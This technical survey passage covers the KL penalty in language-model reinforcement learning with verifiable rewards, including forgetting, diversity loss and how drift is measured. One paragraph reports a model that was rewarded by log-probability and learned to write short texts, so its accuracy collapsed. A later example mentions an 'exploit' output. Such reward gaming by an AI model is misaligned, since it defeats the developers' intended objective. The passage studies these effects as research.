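When the reward is learned, the KL penalty is meant to keep the policy where that reward is accurate. This reason for the penalty mostly disappears when a program can check the answer. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) note in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* that KL-penalised training has attracted most interest for tasks without such checks. As examples of work that improved performance with no penalty (β = 0), they cite the reports on two reasoning models, MiniMax-M1 and Magistral, and two studies of training methods.

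DAPO, a 2025 system for training on reasoning problems, also omits the penalty. According to Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, the argument for omitting it was that it is needlessly conservative for long chains of reasoning. However, the type of reward doesn't fully predict whether a recipe keeps the penalty. Mittal and colleagues list DeepSeek-R1, Kimi k1.5 and Cursor's Composer 2 among the large recipes that keep one, while Gao and colleagues dropped theirs when training on a learned reward. Consensus GRPO also trained without a penalty, using MBR scores that no program had checked.

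Mittal and colleagues ran their own comparison on mathematics with three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, rewarding correct final answers. Accuracy and stability improved as β fell. Removing the penalty worked best on the easier tests. On harder ones, a penalty that pulled the model towards a slightly sharpened version of the starting model sometimes helped marginally.

The same paper shows how much this depends on the reward. In some runs, the reward was the output's log-probability under the starting model instead of its correctness. Qwen2.5-3B started at 58.3% on MATH-500, reached 63.5% at its best checkpoint and ended at 19.6%, while a model of this kind trained on correctness ended at 66.9%. The log-probability reward improved throughout training, so the optimisation was working. Short texts have higher probability, so the policy learned to write them. Fixing the response length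 during training removed this incentive, and the final score was 60.0%.

### Moving the reference or varying the weight

Some developers keep a penalty but periodically replace its reference with the current policy. Bai, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization*, use this method to stabilise training on responses generated by slightly older versions of the model. Such responses are common in large systems, which generate text and update the model at the same time.

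Bai and colleagues use a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. By design, their limits on drift add up each time the reference moves. On eight mathematics tests with Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, the method beat GRPO without a penalty in all seven comparisons that used older responses, by up to 2.58 percentage points. With fresh responses, the two did about equally well.

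Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, vary the penalty by prompt instead. They start from pass@k, the probability that at least one of k samples is correct. If the objective is pass@k minus the usual KL penalty, the optimum is the same as for ordinary reward with a separate penalty weight for each prompt:

β_eff = β / (k(1 − p*)^(k−1))

where p* is the accuracy of the optimal policy on that prompt. Solving their equation for β = 0.1 and k = 4 gives the following accuracies.

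| Accuracy of the reference | Optimum for a single sample | Optimum for pass@4 | β_eff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.996 | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| 0.50 | 1.000 | 0.72 | 1.1 |
| 0.90 | 1.000 | 0.903 | 28 |

The policy hardly changes on prompts it already answers well, so training acts mostly on hard ones. This lowers accuracy when users see only one answer. Matrenok and colleagues estimate the weights once, from samples of the reference model, and report that ordinary single-sample training with these weights matched a method that optimises pass@k directly, with a fraction of the sampling.

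### Why a model can stay close without a penalty

The most ordinary reason models stay close to the base model is that training stops early. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, remark that runs start from the base model and rarely continue to convergence, so the policy typically stays close to it in KL divergence. In Gao and colleagues' experiments without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so a run half as long would reach about a quarter of the divergence.

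Common algorithms also restrain each update. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm Gao and colleagues used, discourages large changes from a recent version of the policy. They found that this slowed the drift from the initial policy and seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty, though they could not explain why. GRPO's clipping has a similar effect on each update but does not limit the total change. For example, fifty successive increases of 20% would multiply a probability by about 9,000.

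The third reason is that reinforcement learning draws its training examples from the model itself. It can't reinforce an answer that the model never samples, whereas supervised fine-tuning can move a model towards text it would almost never have written. The explanation in *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) centres on this difference.

With a correct-or-incorrect reward, a model can reach perfect accuracy without moving far from the reference policy. The closest perfectly accurate policy is the reference policy restricted to correct answers, often called the filtered model, which is 0.69 nats away if the reference is right half the time. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training converges to the closest perfect policy the network can represent. Their proof assumes that each round fits the model's own correct samples almost exactly before new sampling begins,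 and that the set of representable policies has a convenient shape. They acknowledge that the set of policies a neural network can represent does not, in general, have this shape.

### Forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues studied why reinforcement learning seems to damage a model's other abilities less than supervised fine-tuning does. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use. They used GRPO for reinforcement learning, with a reward for success and no KL penalty. For supervised fine-tuning on mathematics and chemistry, they used correct solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o. They ran each method with dozens of settings and compared models that had learned the new task equally well.

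As accuracy on the new task rose, GRPO left scores on six unrelated benchmarks nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them, most sharply after training on mathematics. A robot-control model showed a similar gap between the two methods when it was trained to pick up a can and then tested on opening and closing drawers.

Finding out what predicts forgetting required far more runs than was practical with language models, so the experiments used a small image network. The network learned to name any digit with the same parity as the one in the picture, and its forgetting was measured on pictures of clothing. The table shows how much of the variation in forgetting each measure explained in a quadratic fit.

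| Change measured on the new task | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(π0‖π) | 0.96 |
| KL(π‖π0) | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance | 0.80 |
| Weight change, best of three measures | 0.58 |
| Activation change, best of two measures | 0.55 |

In the language models, KL(π0‖π) explained 71% of the variation. Measuring this divergence takes only prompts from the new task, so a developer can track it without data from older tasks.

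Shenfeld and colleagues also tested what causes forgetting in the image network. They calculated the perfectly accurate labels closest to the original model's behaviour and used them for supervised fine-tuning. The network then forgot less than it did under reinforcement learning, so forgetting depended on the distribution it learned rather than the training algorithm. On the chemistry task, training the model to imitate its own correct answers did about as well as GRPO, while an offline method that learned from both correct and incorrect answers behaved like supervised fine-tuning.

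Fine-tuning on a model's own MBR outputs resembles this imitation of correct answers, so it may share the advantage. However, the Google translation group selected its outputs once, before training, while Shenfeld and colleagues resampled throughout. Shenfeld and colleagues also caution that nobody knows why divergence on a new task should disturb old abilities, or whether it does so in the largest models.

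### Lost diversity

A model can keep its old abilities and still lose most of its alternative answers on the new task. Papers by Dymetman and by Matrenok and colleagues both cite findings that training on checkable rewards raises accuracy on a single sample but improves pass@k much less, and sometimes leaves it below the base model's when k is large.

Suppose training raises accuracy from 60% to 95% on one problem and lowers it from 5% to 0.1% on another. Average accuracy rises from about 33% to 48%, but average pass@64 falls from 98% to 53%, because the model now rarely solves the second problem even in 64 attempts.

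Training loses solutions that the filtered model would keep. Dymetman's explanation begins with the reward, which is the same for every correct answer, so keeping more than one of them does not increase it.

When several answers are correct, training tends to favour the one that is already most common. Suppose a model gives two correct answers with probabilities 0.40 and 0.10, and a wrong one otherwise. Plain gradient ascent, with one adjustable score per answer, raises the score of each correct answer in proportion to its current probability, so the common one pulls ahead. By the time accuracy reaches 99%, the ratio between the correct answers has grown from 4 to about 30, and the rarer one has a probability of 0.03. The model has then drifted 0.76 nats, which is 0.12 nats more than if it had reached the same accuracy with the original ratio.

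A KL penalty can in principle restore the ratio. As β approaches zero, the exact optimum approaches the filtered model, so even a tiny penalty breaks the tie. Dymetman argues that this fails when the network can't represent that optimum. In his toy example, three of five outputs are correct, and the filtered model gives them probabilities of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. One imperfect policy keeps these proportions and is correct 93% of the time. Another is correct 98% of the time but gives a single output 88% of its probability. The second policy scores higher on the penalised objective once β is below about 0.064, so a small β favours a narrow policy that is slightly more accurate.

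Even the exact optimum can put most of its probability on one answer, because a small β greatly magnifies small differences in reward. The penalty then preserves variety only to the extent that the reference model has it and the rewards are tied.

The entropy of the model's next-token probabilities may be a poor measure of the problem, and adding a reward for keeping it high may not help. In *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) promoted entropy in Qwen3-8B in two ways for 500 steps, then continued for another 500 with ordinary GRPO. Entropy rose, but accuracy levelled off no higher than in a run without the intervention.

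They also compared three runs in which the gap in reward between right and wrong answers, divided by β, was 5,000, 2,000 or 200. The run with the smallest ratio levelled off last but ended with lower accuracy. The exact optimum is practically the same for all three, because even a ratio of 200 multiplies the odds of a right answer over a wrong one by exp(200), which makes wrong answers negligible. The differences between the runs therefore came from how they trained, not from the optimum set by the penalty.

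Jia and colleagues had more success by fixing the total reward for each prompt and dividing it among the correct samples. A correct answer therefore earns less when the model usually gets the problem right. Gains reached 10 points on AIME, or three of its 30 problems. Entropy often fell despite these gains, which suggests that lower entropy doesn't always mean worse training.

Nicolicioiu and colleagues studied variety in strategy by having Qwen3-1.7B find paths through graphs with several valid routes of different lengths. They trained one group of models with GRPO and another with self-distillation, both with a KL penalty. In self-distillation, a copy of the model is given a correct solution y' and scores the model's own attempts token by token. The self-distilled models did well on the first attempt, but further attempts solved few new problems, and they failed completely on graphs where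 a missing link had closed some of the routes.

The optimum they derive for self-distillation is

π*(y) ∝ π0(y) exp(E_{y'}[i(y, y')] / (1 + β)), where i(y, y') = log(π0(y | y') / π0(y))

The quantity i(y, y') is high if seeing y' makes y more probable. This is the softened MBR policy, with i as the utility, correct solutions as the evidence and 1 + β as the penalty weight. Solutions that resemble many other correct solutions score highest, so the method favours typical answers over equally correct but less typical ones. An MBR reward with a graded utility would do the same, even if a program first discarded every wrong answer.

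Training on checkable rewards does not always reduce diversity. In experiments by Mittal and colleagues, training Qwen3-4B on correctness without a penalty improved both its accuracy and its pass@k. On the path-finding task, the GRPO models solved many more problems when given more attempts, and a bonus for using different routes made their attempts more varied.

### Measuring drift

A KL divergence of a language model is nearly always an estimate from samples. The simplest estimator draws outputs from π and averages log(π(y)/π0(y)). It is correct on average, but single values can be negative and vary widely. A common alternative averages

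π0(y)/π(y) − 1 + log(π(y)/π0(y))

which has the same mean as long as π can still produce everything that π0 can. It is never negative, and it is less noisy when the two policies are close. It can mislead when training has nearly eliminated some output.

In the running example, the optimal policy for the MBR score at β = 0.1 has a drift of 0.158 nats. This policy produces the exploit C only about once in 940 samples, but C contributes 28% of the alternative estimator's mean. A batch of 64 samples usually contains no C, and the alternative estimator averages 0.113 nats in such batches. The plain log-ratio averages 0.163 nats in the same batches, although its standard error is about 0.06.

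A good estimate of the divergence can still give the wrong gradient when used as a penalty. Differentiating the sampled log-ratios directly gives a gradient that averages zero, so the penalty does nothing. Differentiating the alternative estimator gives, on average, the gradient of KL(π0‖π) instead of KL(π‖π0). Subtracting the log-ratio from the reward works, provided that each token's penalty includes the log-ratios of later tokens as well as its own. Bai and colleagues point out that penalising each token only for its own log-ratio generally leaves out part of the gradient. Summing over all later tokens is noisy for long responses, and they got better results with a limited window of future tokens.

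The order of the two policies matters for measurement too. KL(π‖π0) uses samples from the trained model and is sensitive to new behaviour, while KL(π0‖π) uses samples from the original model and is sensitive to behaviour that has disappeared, including mistakes. If a model's accuracy rises from 50% to 99% with no other change, KL(π‖π0) is 0.64 nats and KL(π0‖π) is 1.61. At 99.99% accuracy they are 0.69 and 3.91. In the example with two correct answers, neither divergence changes much when the alternative is lost, since both are only about 0.1 nats from their values with the original ratio between the answers. Pass@k, or the average similarity between two of the model's own samples, is a better check for that loss.

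Per-token averages make it easier to compare responses of different lengths, but they can move in the opposite direction from the total. If training lengthens responses from 1,000 to 5,000 tokens and the average falls from 0.004 to 0.002 nats per token, the drift per response rises from 4 nats to 10. The bounds from β and N apply to whole responses, so they should be compared with the total.

The best prompts for measuring drift depend on the purpose. In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, prompts from the new task were enough to predict average forgetting, but they can't show which other behaviour has changed. A model can also drift far on a few prompts without changing the average much, so developers who worry about rare failures need the largest values as well as the mean, measured on prompts that could provoke those failures.
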